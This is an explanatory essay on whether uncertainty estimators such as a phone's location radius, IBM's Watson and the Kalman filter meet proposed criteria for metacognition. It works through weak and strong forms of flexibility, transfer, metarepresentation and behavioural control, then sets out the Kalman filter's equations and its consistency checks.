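# Kalman filters, deep ensembles and conformal predictors as test cases for criteria of metacognition

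## Why a simple uncertainty estimate raises a question about self-awareness

Many engineered systems produce an estimate along with a figure for how far it may be wrong. On a phone's map, for example, a blue dot marks the user's estimated position, and a pale circle appears around the dot when the fix is poor. Google tells Maps users that they could be anywhere within the circle, and that a smaller circle means the app is "more certain". The Android Developers site defines the accuracy radius that the phone supplies to an app as the radius at the 68th percentile confidence level. The true position should lie within that radius about 68 times in 100, so the user could also be outside a circle drawn to it.

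An uncertainty estimator outputs a number, an interval or a set that indicates how far a prediction may be wrong. Few people think that such a procedure is aware of itself. Yet a phone can hold both an estimate of its position and an estimate of how accurate that position is. If a person had both, we would say that they knew something and knew how well they knew it. Whether the phone also has this second kind of knowledge depends on what such knowledge requires, which psychologists and philosophers have debated since the 1970s under the heading of metacognition.

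### Two readings of "meta"

The child psychologist John Flavell coined "metamemory" and then "metacognition" in the 1970s, on the model of "metalanguage". Flavell defined metacognition as "knowledge and cognition of cognitive phenomena" (quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). Flavell and Henry Wellman treated it as a branch of social cognition, in which people apply to themselves the general ideas about minds and abilities that they apply to everyone else. On this view, a child who cannot yet attribute mental states has no metacognition, and psychologists of the time did not expect to find it before the end of the preschool years.

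A different tradition began with the control of behaviour. In 1960 George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram described action as a loop that compares the present state with the desired one, acts to reduce the difference, and repeats until no difference remains. Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens later applied the loop to thought. In their scheme, an object level remembers or solves problems, and a meta level contains a model of the object level. The meta level receives feedback from the object level, which is called monitoring, and sends commands back to it, which is called control. For example, a student is monitoring when she judges that her grasp of a chapter is shaky, and exercises control when she reopens the book.

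In *The Meanings of Metacognition*, the philosopher Jennifer Nagel (2014) traces the disagreement between these traditions to the prefix "meta", which can mean "about" or "above". Thinking about thought requires some concept of thought, but a process that stands above another needs only to evaluate and regulate it. Joëlle Proust, the philosopher whose book Nagel was reviewing, holds that animals with little or no grasp of minds can do this. Nagel doubts that the two senses can be separated so cleanly, and cites an experiment by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues, who asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions on which they had behaved assertively. Those who had the harder task of recalling twelve then rated themselves as less assertive, apparently because they took the difficulty as a sign that they were. The effect disappeared when the experimenters suggested that background music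 was interfering with recall. On Nagel's view, a feeling of difficulty guides judgement only when the person takes it to be about a mental state of their own.

Both camps can work with a minimal definition in which a system has metacognition if it monitors its own cognitive processes and uses the result to regulate them. They disagree about what else to require.

### Why researchers look at confidence

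Most evidence for metacognition, in people and in other subjects, comes from studies of confidence. Fleming, Dolan and Frith (2012), in *Metacognition*, define a second-order behaviour as a decision that depends on some other piece of the subject's behaviour, past or future. When a person reports whether a faint light appeared and then rates how sure they are of the report, the rating is second-order. Confidence is easy to study in the laboratory because an experimenter can compare each rating with whether the answer was correct. It also has a natural mathematical definition, the probability that the answer is correct, and a subject can express it without words, for instance by waiting longer for a reward that depends on having chosen correctly. Brain damage can impair the ratings without impairing performance on the task, which suggests that the ratings rely at least partly on separate mechanisms.

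The same authors warn against quickly inferring from a behaviour the process that produced it. Someone who has learned that faint lights cause mistakes can give a low confidence rating whenever the light is faint. That rating uses information about the stimulus and needs no representation of the decision.

Stephen Fleming, a neuroscientist at University College London, has since made the distinction more precise. Fleming (2024), in *Metacognition and Confidence*, separates uncertainty in a world-centred frame, such as uncertainty about the tilt of a line, from confidence in a self-centred frame, which concerns the subject's own answer. The phone shows how small the step between them can be. Let *s* be its position along a street, *X* the signals it has received, and *m* the wall between a café and the bakery next door. Bayes' rule gives a probability curve over positions,

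p(s | X) ∝ p(X | s) p(s),

and the probability that the phone is in the bakery is the area under the curve beyond the wall,

p(bakery | X) = ∫ₘ^∞ p(s | X) ds.

Suppose the curve is a normal distribution that peaks 5 metres past the wall, with a standard deviation of 10 metres. The area under the curve past the wall is then about 0.69, which is the probability that the phone is in the bakery. If an app now announces "you are in the bakery", the probability that the announcement is correct is also 0.69. In people, the two probabilities can differ, because noise affects the decision or new evidence arrives after it. In a phone with neither complication they are always equal, and it is hard to see what we add by applying the probability to the announcement instead of the location.

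Researchers judge confidence in two ways, and a system can do well on one and badly on the other. The first is calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often the judgement is right. A phone's 68 per cent location radius is calibrated if the true position falls within it 68 times in 100. A subject who is 90 per cent confident on average and right 70 per cent of the time is overconfident, which Fleming classes as a metacognitive bias.

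Sensitivity is the degree to which confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. A forecaster in a town where it rains on 70 days in every 100 could predict rain every day with 70 per cent confidence and be perfectly calibrated. But the forecaster's confidence would be the same whether the forecast was right or wrong, so it would not help tell the two apart. Suppose a colleague also predicts rain every day, with 90 per cent confidence on 50 of the days and 50 per cent on the rest, and is right on 45 and 25 of them. The colleague is just as accurate and well calibrated, but averages about 76 per cent confidence when right and 57 per cent when wrong, so lower confidence marks the forecasts that are more likely to be wrong. Measuring sensitivity in real subjects takes some care, since simple correlations between confidence and accuracy also vary with bias and with how well the subject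 does the task.

### Machines with confidence estimates

Scientists have already suggested that machines may have metacognition because they estimate uncertainty. In Scientific American's *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?* (2014), Fleming wrote that some computers may embody a form of metacognition, and gave IBM's Watson as the example. Watson, which beat two human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, generated answers, attached a confidence rating to them, and used the rating to decide whether to press the buzzer. Fleming attributed its victory to computing this rating faster than the champions could tell whether they knew the answer.

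The claim became more important in 2017, when the cognitive neuroscientists Dehaene, Lau and Kouider tied self-monitoring to consciousness. *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* distinguishes two senses of "consciousness". In the first, information is conscious when it is available to the whole system for memory, action and report. The second is self-monitoring, in which a system obtains information about its own processing, such as whether it knows something or has just made an error. The paper equates this with what psychologists call metacognition. Its example is a car with a low-fuel light. The light alone does not make the information available to the rest of the car. A self-monitoring car would keep a list of its subprograms, estimate each one's chance of success at various tasks, and revise the estimates when a part failed.

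According to the review, most machine-learning systems at the time had no self-monitoring. Bayesian models were listed as one of the exceptions because they compute with probability distributions and so keep track of how likely they are to be correct. By that reasoning, a phone that computes a distribution over positions is also an exception. The review is inconsistent here, since it also lists Bayesian inference among the basic unconscious mechanisms of the human brain and suggests that the brain may need further circuits to extract a confidence signal and use it.

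In a letter to *Science* in January 2018, Olivia Carter, Jakob Hohwy and five colleagues objected that many AI systems already have metacognitive capacities such as confidence estimates. If such processes were strong signs of consciousness, they wrote, we would have to admit that some machines are already conscious. Dehaene and colleagues replied that conscious machines would need both global availability and self-monitoring, correctly implemented, and they described self-monitoring as a dedicated process capable of evaluation and criticism. This standard for self-monitoring was much stricter than the one they had applied to the Bayesian models. The question remains, and lists of indicators for consciousness in AI systems now include metacognitive monitoring.

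### The triviality objection

The letter was a case of a more general charge, that a definition of metacognition or self-awareness is too weak if simple devices satisfy it. It can be set out as an argument:

1. A system has metacognition if it monitors its own cognitive processes and uses the result to regulate them.
2. A system that computes how far its own estimate may be wrong, and changes what it does next according to the figure, monitors and regulates itself in this way.
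3. Very simple devices do this. A navigation app that delays a turn instruction while the accuracy radius is large would be one.
4. So very simple devices have metacognition and, if metacognition is a form of self-awareness, a form of self-awareness.

One response is to accept the conclusion and treat metacognition as a function that engineers can easily build. Any link to awareness then has to be shown separately. Some evidence from humans supports this view. Dehaene and colleagues cite typists who slow down after a mistake they have not consciously noticed, which looks like monitoring and regulation without awareness. The drawback is that demonstrating metacognition in an infant, a rat or a language model would no longer be much evidence that the subject is aware of anything.

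Another response is to make the definition of metacognition stricter. Some philosophers, including Peter Carruthers, count uncertainty as metacognitive only when the subject judges itself to be uncertain. The encyclopedia reports their argument that a looser standard would include keeping one's balance. Nagel gives an example closer to the engineered cases. When the brain combines sight and touch, it weights each sense almost optimally by its current precision, so vision counts for less as darkness falls. An engineer would combine two sensors by much the same rule. The brain is using information about the reliability of its own senses, but Nagel writes that nobody counts this as metacognition. The weighting follows automatically from the way groups of neurons encode a signal, because a noisier signal spreads activity over more neurons, which dilutes its influence. The process lacks a separate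 subsystem that takes the reliability as its input.

A higher standard may exclude subjects whom psychologists want to include. Children of 20 months turn to a caregiver for help when they cannot remember where a toy is, but they do not talk about mental states until their third year. If metacognition required them to represent their uncertainty as their own, this behaviour would probably not count. The proposed additional criteria (flexibility, transfer, metarepresentation and control of behaviour) differ greatly in how many subjects they exclude.

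The remaining response is to deny that the estimate is about the system. On this view, the circle on the map shows which places are compatible with the signals the phone has received, and it describes the phone no more than a weather forecast describes the forecaster. Fleming's world-centred frame fits this reading, and a recent philosophical account supports it on different grounds.

### Uncertain information and uncertain systems

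Rosa (2026), in *Can machines be uncertain?*, distinguishes uncertainty in the information a system holds from the system's attitude of being uncertain. A person may feel sure that intelligent aliens live on some distant planet even though their evidence leaves the question open. Someone else may have conclusive evidence that they can learn Italian and still doubt it. So a machine's data can be inconclusive without the machine being uncertain about anything.

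Rosa counts an internal state as uncertainty only if it functions as uncertainty in the system around it. Suppose a neural network outputs 85 per cent confidence in a claim, and the program that contains it treats any claim scoring above 80 as true. The program then reasons and acts as if it were certain. Rosa prefers to say that there is no uncertainty in this system at all, because anyone who says instead that the network is uncertain and the program ignores this needs a rule for when a whole inherits the uncertainty of its parts, and it is unclear what the rule would be.

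If this is right, a circle that the phone only draws on the screen does not make the phone uncertain, though it may make the user uncertain. The case for Watson is stronger, because a low rating kept it from answering. Whether a system is uncertain would then depend on how it uses the number, which is a reason to examine an estimator both on its own and within a system that acts on its output.

But being uncertain is still not metacognition. Rosa imagines Maria, a pupil who knows that there are eight planets but has not yet learned what any of them is. When asked which is the largest, Maria is uncertain, though she cannot consider the candidate answers. Her uncertainty is not a belief that she does not know, either, because small children and animals can be uncertain without having such beliefs. A creature may become uncertain by processing information only about its surroundings. A machine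 could therefore hesitate, withhold an answer and be uncertain in Rosa's full sense without monitoring itself, and step 2 of the triviality argument would fail.

How convincing that is depends on the kind of uncertainty the machine estimates. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or ambiguity in the thing predicted, so an estimate of it is about that thing rather than the machine. Rosa's example is a network that learns from human labels to sort product reviews into sincere and sarcastic ones. The labellers disagree about reviews containing the phrase "Thanks a lot" because the words leave the writer's meaning unclear, and more labels of the same kind would not resolve the disagreement.

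In machine learning, epistemic uncertainty is the part of the uncertainty that more data or a better model would reduce. Rosa uses "epistemic" for inconclusive information, and notes that machine-learning authors mean by it roughly what Rosa calls "subjective". A network that has seen too few animals may classify some bears as mammals and fail to do so with others. Nothing about bears is ambiguous, and a better-trained network would not have this difficulty with the same pictures. The shortfall belongs to the network, so a procedure that measures it measures a fact about the system, whether or not anything in the system represents it as one. This makes it much harder to maintain that such estimates concern only the world.

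## Four criteria for metacognition, each in a weak and a strong form

An estimate of epistemic uncertainty measures a lack of knowledge in the system that produced it, so in one sense it is about that system. Few researchers would call this alone metacognition, and their further requirements usually come down to four. The system should use the estimate flexibly. The estimate should transfer to material on which nobody tuned it. The system should represent its own states, which is called metarepresentation. The estimate should affect what the system does.

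Authors seldom say how much of each they require. The review *Metacognition in psychology* treats metacognition as an umbrella concept and recommends that researchers spell out their assumptions whenever they use it. Each of the four criteria has a reading that a simple device could satisfy and another that is far more demanding. The labels "weak" and "strong" for these readings are only a device for comparing systems. They are not established terms, and some authors who rely on a criterion would accept only its strong form. As tests that a system can fail, the criteria come out like this:

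| Criterion | Weak form: the system passes if | Strong form: the system passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | one estimate can serve several different responses | the system itself changes how it computes or uses the estimate when goals or conditions change |
| Transfer | the estimate stays informative on new inputs to the same task | the estimate stays informative, on a common scale, on different tasks |
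| Metarepresentation | it represents something that is in fact one of its own states | it represents that state as its own |
| Behavioural control | the estimate alters its processing or output | because of the estimate, it abstains, seeks information or works longer |

An estimate is informative if it is at least somewhat sensitive to wrong answers or large errors. Calibration alone does not make it informative. For example, a thermometer that prints "accurate to within two degrees" beside every reading would fail even the weak test of transfer, although the statement may be true on average.

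### Metarepresentation

A metarepresentation is a representation of another representation. "It is raining" represents the weather, and "Ann believes that it is raining" represents a belief of Ann's. For Carruthers and the developmental psychologist Josef Perner, metacognition consists of metarepresentations that thinkers apply to themselves. On this view, someone who is unsure whether it is raining has a first-order state, because her uncertainty is about the weather. She becomes metacognitive when she judges that she is unsure, which requires a concept of uncertainty, belief or knowledge.

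The strong form requires what philosophers call a *de dicto* representation, which picks out its object under a particular description, such as "my own uncertainty". A *de re* representation is about its object under any description or none. If a visitor points at a man and says he looks tired, and the man happens to be the mayor, she has said something about the mayor without representing him as the mayor. Similarly, a system could contain a signal about the reliability of its own memory without being able to classify what the signal is about as a memory, or as its own.

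The strong form excludes creatures that merely respond to difficulty. An animal that declines a hard trial may only be judging that the trial is hard. That judgement reflects something about the animal, because how hard the trial is depends on the animal's abilities. But Perner points out that the same holds for "this room is hot" and "that person is attractive", which nobody counts as metacognitive. According to Proust (2019), a number of developmental psychologists have resisted the evidence from animals because they take "metacognition" to mean reflecting on one's own mental processes, and because even three-year-olds cannot reliably report what they know in verbal tests.

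Proust argues that metacognition does not have the structure of metarepresentation, because it has three properties that metarepresentation lacks. The first is causal contiguity. To find out whether they can recall a name, a person has to start recalling it, and their evaluation draws on that attempt, whereas they can represent Ann's belief about the weather at any time and from any distance. The second is epistemic transparency, since a person has an access to their own attempt that they do not have to Ann's belief. The third is procedural reflexivity. The search for the name supplies the signals that regulate it, so the process bears on itself without requiring any thought about "me" or "my memory".

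*How does metacognition work*, a post by Proust on a philosophy blog, describes a mechanism that would have these properties. Her example is someone who feels that they know a name but cannot yet retrieve it. They cannot be inspecting the content of the memory, because they have not retrieved it, and people can have a strong feeling of knowing from partial information that is wrong. Proust proposes that the evaluation draws on the vehicle of the thought, the neural activity that carries it. Recordings from single neurons in rats point to several usable signals, including how soon the activity begins, how intense it is and how coherent it is. Persistent incoherence predicts failure. The brain stores the relation between such signals and past outcomes, and corrects it as new outcomes come in.

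A defender of the strong form can accept that a process can evaluate a memory search without any concept of memory, but object that this does not show the evaluation is about the search rather than merely varying with it. The novelist R. Scott Bakker raised a version of this worry with Proust in the comments under her post. He pointed out that seeing that it is dark also makes people adjust to the quality of their vision. When he checks on his daughter at night, for example, he slows down or turns on the hall light. He asked why seeing darkness is not metacognitive too. Proust answered that darkness is what a person monitors, not a mechanism that detects and corrects error. Bakker replied that he could not see what evidence would decide between "quality of visual cognition" and "quality of light conditions". Proust then cited the psychologist Robert Hampton's condition that the information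 controlling the behaviour should not be present in the stimulus. Someone can learn to press the switch whenever it is dark without ever assessing how likely she is to misperceive. Proust thought neuroscience could in principle find out whether a brain is making that assessment or only responding to the darkness.

In engineered systems, the code shows what each quantity depends on, so the remaining question is when a quantity that depends on a state also represents it. In *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition* (2014), Shea, Boldt and colleagues distinguish metacognitive information from metacognitive representation. Metacognitive information is any correlation between a signal and a property of a cognitive process, whether or not anything uses it. For example, if a group of neurons in the visual cortex represents the length of a line by its average firing rate, the variance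 across the group indicates how far the neurons agree, and so carries information about how reliable the perception is. If the brain uses this variance to set how much influence the perception has, Shea and colleagues count the variance as a metacognitive representation and its use as metacognition. Their definition appears to include the automatic weighting of sight and touch, which the philosopher Jennifer Nagel gave as an example of something nobody counts as metacognition.

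To pass the weak test, a system must have a quantity that depends on one of its own states and a process that uses that quantity. A quantity that no process in the system uses is at most information, and it is debatable whether it counts as a representation.

### Behavioural control

In *What forms could introspective systems take*, the philosophers Kammerer and Frankish (2023) propose a definition of introspection meant to apply to humans, octopuses, AI systems and aliens. On their account, a system introspects if it represents its own current mental states in a way that makes the information available for "online behavioural control", which means regulating what the system is doing now. For example, a person who notices a strong urge to start an argument may leave the room.

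The definition has three conditions, all interpreted liberally. First, the target must be the system's own current mental states, but this is understood *de re*, so a device could qualify by sorting its states into "this type and that type" without classing either as mental. Second, the process must be representational, in a sense that is neutral between theories of representation. Third, the function must be control, but the information only has to be available for it, so what a person notices in meditation may count even if it never affects their behaviour. On this third condition, the weak test in the table is stricter than the definition, because it requires the estimate to alter something.

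Kammerer and Frankish ask for more in another respect. They assume that introspective information is accessible throughout the system, at the level of the whole person, rather than locked inside a mechanism that the rest of the mind cannot reach. They also assume that it typically leads to beliefs about one's own mind, or to feelings from which such beliefs can form. The assumption of global access matters for the triviality objection that the philosopher Zakharova raises against them in *Missing the Subject*. Zakharova argues that they have defined self-monitoring, which is everywhere, and gives sweating and the immune system as examples. Global access seems to exclude both, since nobody can draw on information inside their immune system when deciding what to do.

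Zakharova's other example, a smart heating system, is harder to exclude. Thermostats in several rooms exchange readings, an assistant program learns the household's habits and sets the temperatures, and the owner's phone receives updates. Kammerer and Frankish could answer that a thermostat's states are not mental states. Zakharova replies that their account does not require a system to represent its states as mental, so the mechanism could be identical in a system that does introspect. Requiring global access does not help much either. In a program with few variables, every part may be able to read every value, so the requirement is demanding only for a system with many separate parts.

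In *How Not to Identify a Research Program Concerning Introspection*, Daniel Stoljar objects to the definition on more general grounds. He argues that it fails to pick out a natural class, one whose members are alike enough that studying some of them teaches us about the others. He invents "bistrospection", the process by which a system represents local restaurants in a way that it can use to control behaviour. A person who searches for nearby restaurants on a phone is bistrospecting, and so are aliens who land outside an Indian restaurant and mistake it for a rival group's fuel store. The two cases have too little in common to support a research programme.

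Stoljar also finds that the definition includes a case its authors want to exclude. They say that a scientist who infers their own mental states from behavioural data or brain images is not introspecting, because with current technology the results would not usually be useful for online control. He gives the example of Jonas Salk, who tested the polio vaccine on himself and presumably acted on what he inferred about his own body. A scientist could do the same with unconscious mental states, and would then fit the definition. Appealing to current technology is also odd in a paper about every possible kind of mind.

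Stoljar's remedy is to add two restrictions. Introspection would concern only conscious mental states, and it would use a "distinctive" process, different from the perception and inference by which we learn about others' conscious states. Kammerer and Frankish had already resisted enriching the definition because a richer one may import assumptions about human minds. For simple systems, the first restriction has a more practical drawback. We would need to know whether a Kalman filter is conscious before we could test it for metacognition, but people hope that testing for metacognition will help to answer such questions.

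The second restriction is easier to apply, since we can ask whether a system learns about its own state in a way that would not work equally well for learning about another system's state. Zakharova criticises an experiment on similar grounds. Comsa and Shanahan had a language model write a passage and then judge from the passage its own "temperature", a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. Zakharova points out that a person or a different model could have made the same judgement from the same passage. A description of an estimator's mechanism should therefore say whether it works from its own internal quantities or only from outputs that anyone can see.

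The restaurant parody does not show that self-monitoring is as miscellaneous as bistrospection. A restaurant has no effect on the workings of the system that represents it, but a system's own states affect its answers, and the system may be able to do something about them. Self-monitoring systems therefore at least face a common problem. How much they have in common depends on what the control is for. Proust makes this point in reply to another slippery slope, from squinting to the pupil of the eye. The pupil's reflex monitors the light that falls on the eye and adjusts the opening, so it has the same loop of monitoring and control. But Proust holds that a process is metacognitive because of its function rather than the structure of its loop, and she excludes the reflex because its function is to protect the eye, not to gain information.

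The strong form of behavioural control likewise requires a system to act on doubt to avoid error, for example by abstaining, seeking information or working longer. Zakharova's heating system, as she describes it, keeps rooms warm but does not act on doubt about a reading. It would pass if it polled a thermostat again because two sensors in the same room disagreed. The weak form excludes only estimates that change nothing, such as a figure that a system computes and never consults.

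### Flexibility and transfer

An estimate may control behaviour in only one way. Shea and colleagues accept that many animals opt out of hard trials, seek more information or bet less when they are likely to be wrong. But they write that even in the best experiments, an internal signal of high confidence might automatically trigger reward-seeking, without the animal needing to learn what the signal means. They still count this as metacognition, of an undemanding sort that simple reinforcement learning could produce. One such skill is weak support for a larger claim, because the signal would play the same role as any other cue, and training could attach the same response to a tone or a coloured light.

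One proposed test would distinguish an animal that can work out the significance of its own confidence from one whose confidence is automatically linked to a response. The animal learns to bet on its own decisions, and then the experimenters reverse the rule, so that seeking the reward succeeds after decisions that are probably wrong and fails after decisions that are probably right. The first kind of animal should be able to learn the new rule, while the second would go on producing the old response. Ordinary reinforcement could also reverse the link slowly, trial by trial, so a quick switch, or one that carried over to other bets, would be better evidence.

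Kammerer and Frankish treat flexibility as a matter of degree. The mechanisms by which we see size and colour are at the inflexible end. The rest of the mind cannot adjust them, so many visual illusions persist after we know they are illusions. Our grasp of social norms is at the flexible end, since we can learn those of a new culture and switch between sets. In between, a creature might control when it introspects and what it attends to, but not the process or the format of the result. The strong test sets a point on this scale by requiring the system to make at least one change in how it computes or uses its estimate, in response to its goals or conditions. If an engineer raises a confidence threshold from 80 to 90, that does not count, because the system did not make the change itself.

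The weak form requires only that the estimate be available for more than one use. A household fuse fails because its wire melts when the current is too high, without producing a figure that could also be used to dim the lights or warn the owner. Most software estimators will pass, because any routine can use a number stored in memory.

The transfer criterion is meant to rule out a different shortcut, a learned rule such as giving low ratings to faint lights, which fails when mistakes have some other source, such as distraction. Transfer tests present new stimuli to find out whether behaviour depends on such surface features. Shea and colleagues cite studies of monkeys, rats and pigeons that used these tests, or recordings from single neurons, and found that internal signals could regulate the behaviour. Passing a transfer test does not establish metarepresentation, because an animal that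 simply judged the new trial to be hard would also transfer at once, so the two criteria need separate tests.

The strong form also requires confidence to be on a common scale across different tasks. Suppose a system identifies birds and adds up handwritten bills. When it is 70 per cent confident in a bird identification, it is right 70 times in 100. When it is 80 per cent confident in a sum, it is right 60 times in 100, and when it is 60 per cent confident, 40 times in 100. Its confidence is informative on both tasks, because higher confidence goes with more correct answers on each. But if it can check only one answer, and must choose between a bird at 70 per cent and a sum at 80, it will check the bird, where its confidence is lower, although the sum is more likely to be wrong.

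Several mechanisms within one mind could supply such a scale. Proust suggests that conscious feelings of certainty or doubt act as a common currency for choosing between courses of action. Shea and colleagues look instead to cooperation between people. They use psychology's distinction between system 1, which covers fast, automatic processes that make no demands on working memory, and system 2, which is slower, depends on working memory and has limited capacity. System 1 metacognition controls processes within one agent. It can use the variance of a signal, the time a process takes or a conflict between two responses to settle which process should drive behaviour, and it can do so without awareness. One neurological patient, for example, adapted to the difficulty of a task without consciously experiencing mental effort.

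This works because the learning processes in a brain have access to that brain's signals, but they have no access to the signals in anyone else's. Shea and colleagues propose that System 2 metacognition makes some of these signals available for verbal report, so that two people can control a shared task together. A hunter can tell a companion that he has seen a rabbit and that his fix on it is reliable, and the companion can weigh the report accordingly. In experiments on joint perceptual decisions, pairs did better when they communicated such signals. The signals they conveyed resembled z-scores, the strength of the internal impression divided by its variability, though Shea and colleagues leave open whether there is a special format for a shared scale. They describe the evidence for their proposal as limited so far.

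Shea and colleagues give system 2 metacognition three functions: making signals available for report, working out what to do about them, and inferring confidence from several weak cues. Engineered systems can easily do the first. A phone passes the accuracy radius of its location estimate to any app with permission to read it, and one program can send its confidence to another in a form that both can use. The second is harder and closer to what the strong form of flexibility tests. The system would have to work out for itself whether a given level of uncertainty calls for more effort, a fresh start or less reliance on a particular source, and revise that judgment when necessary.

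### Bare and embedded systems

Whether a system meets a criterion can depend on where we draw its boundary. Zakharova imagines a thermostat network whose states happen to match a person's mental states closely. On Kammerer and Frankish's definition, the person could then "introspect" by checking the readouts. This would look like self-monitoring if the network were part of the person, but if it is a separate device on the wall, the person is reading an instrument.

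The same thing happens with the blue dot on a phone. If the system is the phone, the circle around the dot only appears on the screen. If it is the phone together with a user who sees the large circle and waits for a better fix, then the system seeks information because of the estimate, and can also say that it is unsure. It passes nearly every test, but only because the user would pass without the phone. A boundary that can expand during the test will sooner or later take in something that passes. The procedure for each case therefore has a fixed order:

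1. Describe the mechanism, including what the uncertainty estimate depends on.
2. Fix the boundary of the system, leaving out any person who reads the estimate or tunes the settings.
3. Test the bare estimator, taken alone.
4. Test the embedded estimator, together with the rule or agent that acts on its output.
5. Record each result as a pass, a fail or disputed.

"Disputed" applies when the mechanism is clear but the answer depends on the meaning of a contested word, such as "represents". For animals, whose mechanisms are only partly known, it also applies when experiments are consistent with more than one explanation. If an estimator embedded in a larger system passes a criterion, the whole system has passed, which is no evidence that the estimator has the property by itself. Embedding can also discard a distinction the estimator makes. Rosa's network distinguishes 85 per cent from 99,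 but the program around it treats both as simply true.

Suppose a simplified phone computes a position and an accuracy radius by a fixed formula and does nothing else with them. It passes the weak form of flexibility, because different apps could use the radius in different ways, but fails the strong form, because the formula never changes. It passes the weak form of transfer if the radius is larger where the errors are larger, including on streets where nobody tuned it. It fails the strong form because it has no other task. Whether it passes the weak form of metarepresentation is disputed, partly because nothing in the phone uses the radius and partly because the radius may describe only which places fit the signals. It fails the strong form of metarepresentation and both forms of behavioural control.

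If the Kalman filter is embedded in an app that withholds turn instructions while the uncertainty radius exceeds 30 metres, the combination passes both the weak and strong forms of behavioural control, because it abstains because of the uncertainty estimate. The app's use of the radius also removes one of the two objections to weak metarepresentation, but the other remains. The combination still fails the other strong forms, since the threshold is fixed, the radius applies to a single task, and nothing in the app represents the uncertainty as the app's own.

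## The Kalman filter and its error covariance

The Kalman filter estimates a changing quantity from noisy measurements, and with each estimate it computes a variance that indicates how large the error is likely to be. Rudolf Kalman published it in 1960. It soon spread through navigation and tracking and played a part in the moon landing, as Möller, Manohar and Bogacz note in *Uncertainty–guided learning with scaled prediction errors in the basal ganglia*. It makes a good first test case because a reader can check every step by hand.

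### Predict, compare, correct

In a simple example, a boat drifts along a canal while a sensor on the bank reports its position, in metres, once a minute. Engineers call the boat's random drift between readings process noise and the error in each reading observation noise. The variance of each is its average squared size. Here the process variance *q* is 1 and the sensor variance *r* is 4, so the boat typically drifts about 1 metre a minute and the sensor is typically off by about 2 metres.

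The filter stores an estimate of the position, x̂, and a variance, P, which is the expected squared error of that estimate. Every minute it goes through three steps.

1. **Predict.** The drift has no preferred direction, so the estimate stays where it is, but the uncertainty grows. With a minus sign marking values from before the new reading, x̂⁻ = x̂ and P⁻ = P + q.
2. **Compare.** A reading z arrives, and the filter subtracts its prediction from it. The difference is the innovation, e = z − x̂⁻. Both the prediction and the sensor can be wrong, so the expected variance of the innovation is S = P⁻ + r.
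3. **Correct.** The estimate moves part of the way towards the reading. The fraction is the gain, K = P⁻ / S, which makes the new estimate x̂ = x̂⁻ + K e. The variance shrinks to P = (1 − K) P⁻.

The gain is the share of the expected squared innovation that comes from error in the filter's prediction rather than in the sensor. If the prediction is poor compared with the sensor, the gain is close to 1 and the estimate moves almost all the way to the reading; the better the prediction is by comparison, the less the estimate moves.

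Suppose the operator knows the boat's starting position only to within about 10 metres, a variance of 100.

| Reading | Predicted variance P⁻ | Gain K | Updated variance P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101.00 | 0.96 | 3.85 |
| 2 | 4.85 | 0.55 | 2.19 |
| 3 | 3.19 | 0.44 | 1.78 |
| 4 | 2.78 | 0.41 | 1.64 |
| 5 | 2.64 | 0.40 | 1.59 |
| Eventually | 2.56 | 0.39 | 1.56 |

The variances settle where a minute of drift adds as much variance as a reading removes. Setting P⁻ equal to 4P⁻ / (P⁻ + 4) + 1 gives the equation (P⁻)² − P⁻ − 4 = 0, whose positive solution is (1 + √17) / 2, or about 2.56. The updated variance is then about 1.56, which corresponds to a typical error of 1.25 metres, compared with 2 metres for the sensor alone.

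Most applications track several quantities at once, such as position and velocity. The estimate is then a list of numbers, and P is a table called the error covariance matrix. Its diagonal holds the variance of each quantity, and the other entries show how errors in one quantity go with errors in another. The steps keep the same form:

x̂⁻ = F x̂ + B u  
P⁻ = F P Fᵀ + Q  
S = H P⁻ Hᵀ + R  
K = P⁻ Hᵀ S⁻¹  
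x̂ = x̂⁻ + K (z − H x̂⁻)  
P = P⁻ − K S Kᵀ

F describes how the quantities change from one step to the next, B u adds the effect of any steering command, and H picks out what the sensors measure. Q and R are the matrix versions of *q* and *r*. The covariances allow a filter that receives only positions to estimate velocity as well. If the boat is repeatedly measured ahead of its predicted position, the correction also raises the velocity estimate.

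### A variance that does not depend on the readings

In both versions of the formulas, the reading z appears only in the innovation, and the innovation appears only in the estimate. No reading enters P⁻, K or P, so anyone with the noise settings could have written out the table above before launching the boat. An engineer short of computing power can store the gains in advance and leave the variance out of the running program.

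Suppose the filter has settled and predicts that the boat is at 50 metres. A reading of 51 would move the estimate to 50.4, and a reading of 90, perhaps caused by the signal bouncing off a bridge, would move it to 65.6. The updated variance is 1.56 in both cases, which implies a 95 per cent probability that the boat is within about 2.4 metres of the estimate. After the reading of 90, however, the boat is almost certainly still near 50, so the estimate is off by about 15 metres, or 12 of the filter's standard deviations.

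If the equations are linear, the noise is normally distributed and the settings are right, the size of the innovation carries no information about the error that remains after the correction, so the filter is correct to leave it out of the variance. A reading of 90 would then be so improbable that the formulas don't need to allow for it. The variance does depend on whether a reading arrives. If the sensor drops out for five minutes, the filter keeps predicting without correcting, and the variance climbs from 1.56 to 6.56. The variance also depends on which sensor supplied the reading, if the engineer has entered a separate noise variance for each. In the extended Kalman filter, a version for curved relationships, the readings affect the variance indirectly, because the filter approximates each curve by a straight line at its current estimate.

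Wrong settings can make the plain filter report far too small an error. Suppose an engineer believes that the boat hardly drifts and sets the process variance to 0.01 when it is really 1. The gain then settles at about 0.05, so the estimate lags far behind the boat. The filter reports a variance of 0.2, or a typical error of 0.44 metres, but the actual mean squared error is 9.6, or a typical error of 3.1 metres, seven times as large. The reported variance stays the same however long the filter runs, because the filter computes it from the settings and never checks it against the measurements.

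### Checking the variance against the errors

In *Weak in the NEES?*, Chen, Heckman and colleagues (2018) call a filter consistent if its covariance correctly describes its errors, and write that such a filter is "'aware' of how wrong it could actually be". This property is calibration, and a person can establish it by testing the filter from outside, without the filter having access to the result.

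One test divides the squared error of the estimate by the variance that the filter reported. This requires the true position, which is available in simulations or from a better instrument. The other test needs only the readings. It divides the squared innovation, e², by the innovation's expected variance, S, to give the normalised innovation squared. If the filter is consistent, this figure follows a chi-squared distribution and its average equals the number of quantities measured, which is 1 on the canal. For the filter with the wrong drift setting, the average would be about 3.5, and engineers call such a filter optimistic, or overconfident. An average well below 1 would make it pessimistic.

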